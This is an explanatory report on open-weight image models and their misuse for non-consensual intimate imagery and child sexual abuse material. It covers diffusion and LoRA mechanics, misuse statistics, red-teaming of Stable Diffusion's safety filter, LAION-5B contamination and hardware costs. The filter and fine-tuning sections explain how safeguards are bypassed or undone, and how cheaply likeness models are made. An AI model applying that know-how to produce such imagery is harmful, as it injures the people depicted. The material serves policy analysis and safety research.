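# Access barriers to open-weight image models and whether technical guardrails can prevent their misuse

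## How open-weight image models work and what a guardrail is

An image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description. Some companies keep their image models on their own servers and let customers send requests to them. The operators of these closed models, which include Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, can filter, log and block requests. Other companies publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download, run on their own machine and alter. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux family are among the best-known of these open-weight models. Once an open-weight model is released, its maker can no longer filter, log or block what people ask it for.

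Two kinds of abuse have made open-weight image models a policy problem: non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means sexual images of children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) applies the term AI CSAM to any sexually explicit depiction of a child created or edited with AI, including images of invented children and altered photographs of real ones. A person who wants to make such images with an open-weight model still needs hardware, some skill and often photographs of the victim. How far these access barriers hold people back, and whether technical safeguards add anything once the model file is public, depends a good deal on how the models work.

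### From noise to picture

The open-weight models at issue are nearly all diffusion models. Training one takes a very large collection of captioned pictures, often billions. The developer's software mixes random noise into a picture and has a neural network estimate what the noise was. If x₀ is the picture and ε the noise, the network receives

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ runs from nearly 1 (a picture with barely a speck on it) to nearly 0 (pure static). The network also receives the caption c and the noise level t. The software then adjusts the network so as to shrink the squared error between the true noise ε and the estimate ε̂(xₜ, t, c). Many newer models train on a close variant of this, but the principle is the same: the network learns which part of a noisy grid does not belong to a picture that fits the caption.

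Generation runs the process backwards. A component called the text encoder breaks the prompt into small pieces, or tokens, and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program fills a grid with random numbers. The denoising network, usually the largest component, uses the encoded prompt to estimate the noise in the grid. The program subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the cleaner grid back in. After a few dozen rounds in older models, or only a handful in some newer ones, the grid holds a compressed picture, which the image decoder expands into pixels. Working with compressed pictures is one reason these models fit into the memory of a home graphics card.

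No step in this sequence checks what the picture shows. The model also doesn't need to have been trained on an example of exactly what a user asks for. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that a model trained on harmless pictures of children and on adult sexual material may be able to combine the two. Keeping CSAM out of the training data is therefore necessary, but it does not guarantee that the model cannot produce it.

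### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. Current image models have from about a billion to tens of billions of them. Running the model means doing arithmetic with these numbers. A computer that has the file of weights can do this without an internet connection, so no company receives the prompt or sees the picture. Anyone who has the file can also change the model by overwriting some of the numbers. The developer cannot recall the file or force an update on it.

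The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of new images. DreamBooth adjusts the entire model. Textual inversion leaves the model's weights unchanged and teaches it one new "word" for a subject. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains more numbers than textual inversion but fewer than DreamBooth, and it matters most here because it takes little computing power. A block of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. LoRA freezes that block and adds to it the product of two thin blocks, say 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000, which together contain 20,000 numbers. Only those 20,000 change during training. The result is a small add-on file that works with the original model and that people can share separately.

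Fine-tuning a model on pictures of a single subject is called personalisation. The model learns to associate a label with that subject and can then generate images of it in new scenes. The technique works the same way for a dog, a chair or a person. A fine-tuned model or LoRA that reproduces one real person is called a likeness model, and some are shared for making child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation whose analysts find and assess CSAM worldwide, examined one dark web forum in December 2025 and found 202 models on offer. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), some of them reproduced identified abuse victims, child actors and young athletes.

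A user can also start from a photograph, without personalising the model. In inpainting, the model regenerates a chosen region of an existing picture and leaves the rest unchanged. Photo editors use this to remove strangers from holiday snapshots. Nudification services use the same kind of editing to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images.

Open image models have many lawful uses. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists recreation, graphics and art as the positive uses they made possible. An illustrator can train a LoRA on her own drawings, a furniture maker can train one on his catalogue, and a researcher can examine the weights to see what a model has learned. The case for openness starts with these uses, most of which would be harder or more expensive with a closed model.

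### Five places for a guardrail

A guardrail is any technical measure meant to stop a model from producing forbidden images. Training-data filtering removes a kind of image from the data before training begins, so that the model never learns to draw it. Concept removal, or unlearning, alters the weights after training so that the model loses an ability it had. The developer builds both measures into the file that the public downloads.

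An output filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks each finished picture and withholds some of them. Similar programs check the prompt. Users of an open-weight model receive the filter as code alongside the weights, and they can run the weights without it.

The same filter is much stronger on an operator's server, because the customer never has a copy of it. OpenAI combined several safeguards in DALL-E 2, a closed model it released in April 2022. Kamachee and colleagues list filtered training data, a block on explicit prompts and celebrity names, a check on finished images, registration by email, suspension of suspicious accounts and continuous updates. Researchers later got some sexual images past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anybody used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

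The remaining place for a guardrail is the hosting platform, a site such as Civitai or Hugging Face from which people download models and LoRAs. A platform can refuse or take down a model made for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers publish models, a few platforms distribute them, and many more people modify them, re-upload the results and build applications on top. They call the developers and platforms bottlenecks. A takedown doesn't affect copies that people already have, though it may make new copies harder to find.

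A person who has the weights on a hard drive has complete control over the surrounding software. The operator's server is irrelevant because the model no longer runs there, and the platform's rules matter only when that person wants another model. Guardrails inside the file are harder to undo. The user cannot reverse the developer's choice of training data or instantly undo a concept removal, but can try to restore the missing ability by training the model further. The amount of effort this takes is the model's relearning resistance.

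Much of the argument about open-weight models depends on how much effort it takes to remove a guardrail. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that careful selection of training data makes a model more resistant to tampering, but that determined fine-tuning can still undo this protection. They rely on a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, which tested language models and so is only indirect evidence about image models. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also note that many older models without such filtering remain easy to get, which better protection in new models does not change.

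### How much material the hotlines count

Most of the striking percentages in statistics on AI-generated CSAM seem less dramatic or mean something different when read alongside the underlying counts.

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The total rose by only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). These figures imply roughly 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, and about 4,600 still images in 2025. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of still images fell by about a third. Category A, the most serious class in British law, accounted for 65% of the AI-generated videos, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

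The number of AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse has since risen again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it counted in all of 2025. These newer figures exclude videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so they are not comparable with the earlier figure of 8,029.

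AI material is still a small share of the CSAM that the IWF handles. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports with realistic AI CSAM in 2025, up from 193. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) puts all reports the IWF confirmed that year at 312,030. The AI reports were therefore about one in 640, although a single report can cover many images. The counts also depend on where analysts look, because one forum can add many images. In 2023, according to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the IWF found over 20,000 suspected AI-generated explicit images on one dark web forum in one month, though it classed only a minority as illegal.

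The American figures need more care. US companies must report suspected CSAM on their services to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports linked to generative AI numbered 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page at first gave 1.5 million. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon and concerned pictures from the public web that it had scanned before training its own models on them, not images made by AI. Amazon later had people review its 1,098,047 reports, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.60% as false alarms.

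The confusion came from a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on the reporting form. Press coverage had presented 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, but Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* showed in January 2026 that 380,000 of those reports, or 78%, came from Amazon.

NCMEC now puts the 2025 total at more than 400,000. The current version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page divides it as follows:

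| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user generating or possessing AI CSAM | over 7,000 |
| A user trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| A user applying AI to an existing CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Other exploitation, for example through chatbots | over 3,000 |
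| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | over 200,000 |

About half of the reports don't specify how AI was involved, and fewer than one in fifty clearly concerns a user who made or held AI CSAM. The 2024 figure also includes reports about grooming guides and nudification apps, as Kamachee and colleagues note in a footnote. Pfefferkorn adds that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, and it is unclear whether the 67,000 includes them. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) reports a rise of more than 8,400% in two years. The arithmetic from 4,700 to 400,000 is correct, but both totals combine different kinds of reports, so the rise is a poor guide to the number of images.

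A more reliable count comes from NCMEC's own staff, who labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that submitted files flagged just over 11,000 as AI-generated. For comparison, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 61.8 million files of all kinds in company reports for 2025 alone. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender had direct access to the child.

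None of these totals separates open-weight from closed models, and the CyberTipline probably misses much of what open-weight models produce. Companies file over 99% of its reports, and they can only report what passes through their services. Images that someone generates at home enter the count only if he uploads them somewhere.

Neither tally includes adults. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI to make NCII is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe the harm is.

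## Stable Diffusion's 2022 release and the filter its users could switch off

In April 2022 OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a limited number of trusted users and kept the model on its own servers. Four months later the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model of comparable quality, as a file anyone could download. Both companies took steps to prevent sexual images, but with sharply different results. This was partly because Stable Diffusion was open, and partly because OpenAI had filtered its training data while Stability AI had done little filtering.

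### What OpenAI did before and after training

OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise graphic violence and sexual content, starting with a few hundred examples of each and then having people label more images where the classifiers went wrong. It ran the classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, with a threshold low enough to catch nearly everything objectionable. This removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the discarded pictures were not objectionable. OpenAI accepted that loss because it is much easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget what it has learned.

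To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material, but it also generated almost only images of men when prompted for a chief executive. The filter had cut captions with the word "woman" by 14% and those with "man" by 6%, perhaps because the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often. OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

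OpenAI also ran checks on its server. According to *DALL·E 2*, these included techniques to prevent photorealistic faces of real people, which bear directly on NCII. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations and closed accounts. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, that would be at most roughly 450 confirmed violations. The figures are weak evidence of how the general public would have behaved, because OpenAI had hand-picked these users and could only count what its own system flagged, but it could act on the violations it found.

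### Twelve days in August

Stability AI announced the release of Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to the public on 22 August. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), published between those dates, reported that just over a thousand researchers had access. It also warned that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. The developers added an output filter three days before the public release.

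Stability AI had planned to give the weights to people who signed up and explained why they wanted them. Someone leaked them a few days early, according to a 2022 essay by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, and the sign-up then mattered very little. ActuIA reports that users of the message board 4chan were already making nude images with the leaked copy. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, later told reporters that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market" (Fortune, 2023).

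Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter as an "AI-based Safety Classifier included by default", with parameters that users could readily adjust. Its stated purpose was to remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user". Like a search engine's safe-search setting, such a filter helps people avoid nudity but does not stop a user who wants to generate it.

### How the filter judged a picture

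The developers did not document the filter, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the public code. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, converts the finished picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Pictures and phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The filter compares the picture's embedding e with 17 stored embeddings c₁ to c₁₇, each of which represents a forbidden concept. The measure is cosine similarity,

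cos(e, cᵢ) = (e · cᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Each concept has its own threshold tᵢ. If cos(e, cᵢ) exceeds tᵢ for even one concept, the user gets a black picture. Three further embeddings represent depictions of children. When a picture comes close to one of these, the software lowers the 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily.

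The developers published the concepts only as numbers, to spare users the explicit words, but Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, so the filter did not check for violence or gore. That included violence against children, because the three embeddings for children only tighten the check for sexual content. The filter also did not check whether a picture showed a real person, so it treated a nude of somebody's colleague the same as a nude of an invented adult.

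The filter let some sexual images through and blocked some harmless ones. In one small test it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit and none of the equivalent pictures of Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz. Schramowski (2023) chose other classifiers to score images in *Safe Latent Diffusion* because this one raised so many false alarms. False alarms also give people with innocent purposes a reason to do without a filter. Whoever runs the software could still switch off a more accurate filter. Rando and colleagues concluded that careful selection of the training data would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter.

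### The licence

Stability AI also relied on terms of use. The model came with the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022) from CompVis, the Munich research group where much of the work on the model began. The licence, named for its mix of open access and "responsible AI" conditions, forbids unlawful uses, exploiting or harming minors "in any way", and defaming or harassing others. It does not mention pornography, so it permits lawful pornographic images of invented adults. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must pass on the same restrictions.

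The license reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, and it asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. However, the licensor has no way to remotely restrict or update weights that a user has downloaded. The copyright grant is also perpetual and irrevocable, and no clause expressly withdraws it from a user who breaks the rules.

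A licensor could still sue, but it would first have to learn of the breach and identify who was responsible. Someone who took the leaked file, or a later copy from another site, never gave Stability AI a name and can keep the pictures on their own machine. Kamachee and colleagues therefore call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. Such terms probably have more force against a business with an address and a reputation, such as a company that builds an app on the model. Someone making CSAM already risks prison, so a possible claim for breach of licence adds almost no deterrent.

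### Ten models in 2024

Two years after the release, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested what the most popular Stable Diffusion models would generate. They chose the five most downloaded models on each of Hugging Face and Civitai as of 16 June 2024, including both Stability AI's own releases and fine-tuned versions. They wrote 50 prompts for nudity, sexual acts, several kinds of violence and compromising pictures of public figures, and ran each prompt 20 times per model with different random seeds. They sorted the resulting 24,000 images with commercial moderation software.

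None of the models refused any prompts, and on average 35.5% of the images counted as safe. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest model in the group, had the highest share at 55.13%, and a fine-tuned model from Civitai had the lowest at 18.38%.

A refusal has to come from software around the model, so the absence of refusals is not very surprising. Schneider and Hagendorff do not mention whether they ran the filter that came with the early models. A "safe" image also does not mean that a safeguard worked. In 54% of the pictures of nude men, for example, the model had cropped the figure at the waist. Most of the pictures of public figures were unrecognisable or unconvincing, and Schneider and Hagendorff rated the risk from them as low. That finding covers only general-purpose models, because they did not test likeness models.

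### Whether the misuse was foreseeable

Earlier ways of faking an intimate picture took skill, time or a large collection of photographs of the victim, and the new image models reduced the need for all three. Casper and colleagues argued in 2022 that DALL-E 2 had shown that a developer could keep such a model under control. After DALL-E 2, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model with a filter that worked poorly and that users could disable. Reddit soon had to ban several forums for AI-generated pornography, less than five months after DALL-E 2's release.

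Some critics of the release accepted that image generators for offensive content were probably inevitable, but they objected to its timing because each delay gives regulators and safety researchers more time to catch up. They wanted companies to be held responsible for every foreseeable consequence of a release, including uses the companies had forbidden.

The filter supports their case. Its developers had included three concepts for children and made the check for sexual content stricter when an image matched one of them, so they had evidently thought about sexual images of children before the release. Kamachee and colleagues add that Stability AI never publicly reported any adversarial testing for intimate imagery.

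Casper and colleagues also blamed OpenAI, which had proved that such a model was possible and published many of the details. They wrote that OpenAI hardly discussed copycats in its risk report. The company had in fact raised the point, but went ahead with its preview. The AI Incident Database reproduces a passage in which OpenAI warned that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies".

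In its release statement, Stability AI described ethical and legal use as "your responsibility", hoped that everyone would act accordingly, and asked the community to help improve the filter. It promised that the technology would "transform the way we communicate". The company's later *Stable Safety* added that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". A reader who replied to Casper and colleagues argued more concretely that free software reaches artists who cannot pay for a subscription, that people can adapt it to other languages, and that legislation and policing are better tools against abuse than withholding the technology. Casper and colleagues had seen little social benefit in image generators beyond entertainment, which understates their value.

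Outsiders found the gaps in Stable Diffusion's filter because the code was public, which is some evidence that openness helps people inspect a model's safeguards. OpenAI never published the exact concepts that its own filter blocked, but it could fix a fault for every user at once, which Stability AI could not do. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The Decoder reported that the company's head, Emad Mostaque, told critics that nobody had explained why a model should include both sexual images and pictures of children.

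### LAION-5B and the end of version 1.5's main page

The 1.x models had learned from both. Their training pictures came from LAION-5B, a public dataset compiled by the nonprofit LAION with funding from Stability AI. It contains links and captions for about 5.85 billion pictures on the web, and developers download the pictures themselves.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published in December, showed that some of those links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel compared image hashes (digital fingerprints) with those of known CSAM, and used similarity searches and classifiers to find further candidates. The researchers did not look at the abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according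 to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that the dataset contained CSAM in public chats as early as 2021.

The validated cases amount to about one link in 5.8 million, and Stable Diffusion trained on only parts of the dataset. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Thiel writes that the material does not necessarily influence the model drastically beyond the model's ability to combine sexual activity with children, but "likely does still exert influence". Repeated copies of one picture are a particular concern because they reinforce the image of a specific victim.

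LAION withdrew the dataset at once, and complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication. It released a cleaned version on 30 August 2024. To avoid opening suspect links, it compared more than 16 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre with hashes it had already computed for its own entries (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. Many of the other links were probably dead, so LAION treats the total as an upper limit. The method detects only images that the two organisations had already identified. A stricter edition also leaves out most sexual images, and is about 176 million entries smaller than the original.

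None of this altered a model that had already learned from the old data. Thiel had recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version offenders used most. Stability AI had supplied computing power for it, but another company, Runway, published it in October 2022. The model stayed on its main Hugging Face page for eight months after Thiel's report, until Runway took it down on 29 August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of code it no longer maintained.

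Other platforms, including GitHub and Civitai, appear to have left their copies up. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, published in November 2024 by the American child-safety nonprofit Thorn, reported that models derived from version 1.5 were still the most popular means of making AI CSAM in dark web communities. Thorn wants platforms to remove version 1.5 and its derivatives, but it doubts that cleaner training data would have been enough. Hobbyists had trained the offenders' preferred versions further on adult sexual images, and Thorn thinks the original developers' precautions would have had limited effect unless those hobbyists had taken the same care. Thorn bases this judgement on patterns of use, and no one can test it on a model already in circulation.

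## The hardware and photographs needed to run a model or teach it a face

Running an open-weight image model at home requires a computer with enough memory to hold it. The main limit is usually VRAM, the memory on the graphics card, because the card does most of the arithmetic and works fastest when the whole model fits in VRAM. This barrier is easier to measure than skill or motivation because the memory a model needs can be calculated.

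### How much memory a model takes

The sum is

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Developers often publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes. Working memory holds the unfinished picture and the intermediate results.

The denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, according to *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), so it takes up 1.72 GB. The text encoder adds 0.25 GB and the image decoder 0.17 GB. Including working memory, the site localmodel-run estimates a peak of about 3.7 GB for a small picture. The original code needed a graphics card with at least 10 GB of memory, according to Greptile's *Stable Diffusion*. Later software runs the same model with less by moving parts of it between the card and the computer's ordinary memory, and DiffSynth-Studio's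 *Stable Diffusion* documentation lists a minimum of 2 GB.

SDXL, which Stability AI released in 2023, has 3.5 billion parameters, which take up 7 GB at 16 bits each. The company wrote in *Announcing SDXL 1.0* that the model should work on consumer graphics cards with 8 GB of memory. FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters, according to Black Forest Labs, so its denoising network alone takes up 24 GB at the same precision. The text encoders, the decoder and working memory typically bring the total to over 30 GiB (about 32 GB), according to *ConvRot* (2025).

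The largest open-weight image model still appears to be HunyuanImage 3.0, which the Chinese company Tencent released in September 2025. Spheron's *HunyuanImage-3.0 GPU Requirements* lists 83 billion parameters and estimates peak memory use at 181 GB. Tencent requires at least three data-centre cards with 80 GB each, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Tencent Announces Hunyuan Image 3.0 Release* (2025). The model uses only about 13 billion parameters at any one step, which saves computing time but little memory, because the next step may need different ones.

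### What lower precision saves and costs

Memory also shrinks if the software stores each parameter in fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. For the weights alone, the sum gives:

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, with text encoder | 0.98 billion | 2.0 GB | 1.0 GB | 0.5 GB |
| SDXL, with text encoders | 3.5 billion | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | 1.8 GB |
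| FLUX.1, denoising network only | 12 billion | 24 GB | 12 GB | 6 GB |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 83 billion | 166 GB | 83 GB | 42 GB |

Measurements agree closely with this arithmetic. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) ran several models at both 16 and 8 bits. Moving to 8 bits should save one byte per parameter, and peak memory fell by 5.6 GB for a model with 5.6 billion parameters and by 7.1 GB for one with 7 billion. The peaks, such as 39 GB for SDXL, are a poor guide to what a home user needs, because the experiment generated pictures in batches on large professional cards.

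The cost of quantisation is rounding error. To store a weight w in k bits, a common method computes

s = max|w| / (2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)

for a whole block of weights and then keeps only the whole number nearest to w/s. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 1.4 and all the others are below 0.1. At 8 bits the step s is about 0.011, and most of the small weights survive in rough form. At 4 bits the step is 0.2, so every small weight rounds to zero. One outlier has then erased the rest of the block.

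*SVDQuant* (2024) deals with this by splitting off a thin part of each block, made of two narrow matrices like a LoRA, which absorbs the outliers and stays at 16 bits. The rest is reduced to 4 bits. For a block of m rows and n columns, a thin part of width r increases the number of parameters by a fraction (mr + nr)/mn, which is about 2% for a block of 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns with a width of 32. The method cut FLUX.1's memory use by a factor of 3.5, enough to run it on a laptop graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and largely preserved image quality in the developers' tests. Existing LoRAs also work with the smaller version.

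Image quality eventually collapses as a model's weights are compressed to fewer bits. *OrbitQuant* (2026) compressed three image models to 3 bits, and they stayed close to the 16-bit originals on a test of whether pictures match their prompts. With 2-bit weights, the rival methods scored near zero on every model, and *OrbitQuant*'s method remained usable only on the FLUX models. A user therefore loses fairly little quality at 4 bits. Someone who wants a single convincing picture can also generate many and throw away the bad ones.

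### Graphics cards, phones and rented machines

The RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, usually has 12 GB of video memory, and the hardware company D-Central says SDXL runs comfortably on it. The RTX 3090, from 2020, and the RTX 4090 have 24 GB. Dataconomy's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is launched for consumer-level GPUs* (2024) lists FLUX.1 among the models for cards with at least 20 GB. FLUX.1 needs more than that at 16 bits, so the figure presumably depends on lower precision or using some ordinary memory.

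Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on much smaller devices. The chip maker Hailo offers an 8-bit version that takes up 1.00 GB and, according to Hailo's *Stable Diffusion 1.5* page, makes one picture every 16 seconds. Hugging Face also hosts a version for Apple's processors, described in its *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. Many recent phones have 8 GB of memory or more, so memory alone should not stop them from running this model. Most phones can't run the larger models.

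People without a suitable graphics card can rent one by the hour. Thunder Compute's prices started at $0.35 an hour in August 2026. In mid-2026, Spheron charged from $0.67 an hour for enough memory to run HunyuanImage 3.0, the largest open model, at 4 bits, and from about $1.82 an hour for enough to run it at its full 16-bit precision. Four hours at full precision would therefore cost about $7. The customer chooses the software, so no one else has to check the images, but the rental company has an account and usually a payment record that could identify the customer.

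Paying per image is cheaper still. Replicate's *flux-dev* page lists a price of 2.5 cents for each image from FLUX.1. Replicate runs the model, so it can filter prompts and images, much as the operator of a closed model does. A person who wants to avoid such checks has to buy a graphics card or rent a machine, but neither is expensive for a hobby.

### Whether newer models have raised the barrier

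Between 2022 and 2025, the largest open-weight image models grew from about 1 billion parameters to 83 billion. Few home users could run the biggest ones. FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and needs 90 GB of VRAM to load completely, and 64 GB even in a low-memory mode. Nvidia's Michael Fukuyama called this "virtually out of reach for any consumer card" in *FLUX.2 Image Generation Models Now Released, Optimized for NVIDIA RTX GPUs*.

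Fukuyama's post also announced an 8-bit version that needs 40% less memory. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* page describes a 4-bit version for the RTX 4090 with the text encoder on a remote server, which saves VRAM but sends every prompt to someone else's computer.

Some of the newest models are large. Nvidia released the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model on 25 November 2026. Its reference set-up uses four 80 GB graphics cards, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). At 16 bits per parameter, the weights should take up only about 60 GB, so four cards are probably more than the minimum.

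Other developers have gone back to smaller models, and these are now among the best:

- FLUX.2 klein has versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters for cards like the RTX 3090, according to The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing*.
- Qwen-Image-2.1, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 7 billion and runs on consumer cards. gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026) reports scores that match or beat several closed models.
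- *LLaDA-Image* has 6 billion and set a record for open models on one benchmark.
- FLUX 3 Image Klein, from October 2026, has 5.6 billion. It came first in its maker's internal tests, ahead of larger open models, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026).

These rankings come mostly from the developers, but they show the same trend. The supporting parts are shrinking too. *The Weight Is Over* (2026) replaced the 4-billion-parameter text encoder in FLUX.2 klein with a 0.6-billion-parameter one and a small translating network. At 16 bits, this reduces the component from 8 GB to about 1.6 GB. The resulting editor shows its first picture in under a second on recent graphics cards.

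Larger models would raise the barrier only if people had to use them. In early 2026, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang) traced more than 42% of the AI-made sexual images on a 4chan board to the Stable Diffusion family. The paper used a commercial detector to identify the models, so the share is approximate. Older models produce worse pictures. When Podell and colleagues let users choose between the outputs of four models, users chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 8% of the time, basic SDXL 37%, and SDXL with an additional refining model 48%. But SDXL runs on an 8 GB card, so much of the improvement users noticed in 2023 required only a few more gigabytes of memory.

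### The Oxford count of likeness models

Running a model isn't enough to produce a picture of a particular private person, who probably wasn't in its training data. To make one, the user traditionally needed a likeness model and a collection of photographs to train it on. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a three-part study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many such models people had already made and shared.

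By the end of 2024, the public records of models on Civitai included 34,439 with the tag "Celebrity", which almost always meant a model made to produce photorealistic images of a real person. These models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022, and 80% of them were LoRAs. The average model had about 430 downloads, and the hundred most popular accounted for only about a tenth of the total, so demand went well beyond a few film stars.

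Uploading was more concentrated. One user uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders shared just one. Money seems to have mattered little, since tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500.

Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face and labelled each by hand from its name and description. About 2,080 were likeness models, and 96% of these depicted women. Only about 200 were on Hugging Face.

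Flux needed several times as much memory as Stable Diffusion 1.5, but this did little to deter people from making or downloading likeness models based on it. Uploads of likeness models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released the first Flux models. By the end of the year, likeness models based on Flux had 722,000 downloads on Civitai in the sample, almost as many as the 759,000 for those based on the much older Stable Diffusion family. In December, 44% of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai were likeness models.

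The third part of the study covered the platforms' rules and the effort of making a likeness model. Some of the most popular models used around 200 photographs of a person, but many descriptions mentioned as few as 20. An online video advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a card with 24 GB of VRAM. Hawkins and colleagues did not train a model themselves, so these are claims by hobbyists, who may leave out failed attempts and the time spent preparing pictures. The study's conclusion that a consumer-grade laptop is enough also seems optimistic, because 24 GB is a lot for a laptop, and the laptop version of the RTX 4090 has 16 GB. However, Spheron rents out a card with at least 45 GB for $0.67 an hour, or about 17 cents for 15 minutes.

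The targets included people who were not famous. Hawkins and colleagues mention one person, tagged both "Celebrity" and "Instagram", who had fewer than 10,000 followers. This is only one example, but 1,165 models had an Instagram tag and others referred to TikTok, Twitch or YouTube. Models of classmates or former partners would be hard to find on a public platform, because few strangers would want to download them.

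The study shows that likeness models were plentiful, but not how many sexual images people made with them. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues read only metadata and generated no pictures. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, and the true share of models meant for such images could be much higher. Download counts don't measure use either, since one person may download a model and never open it while another makes thousands of pictures with it. The study also leaves out models that people kept private or shared elsewhere, and it predates Civitai's 2025 bans.

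### Why LoRA makes a likeness cheap

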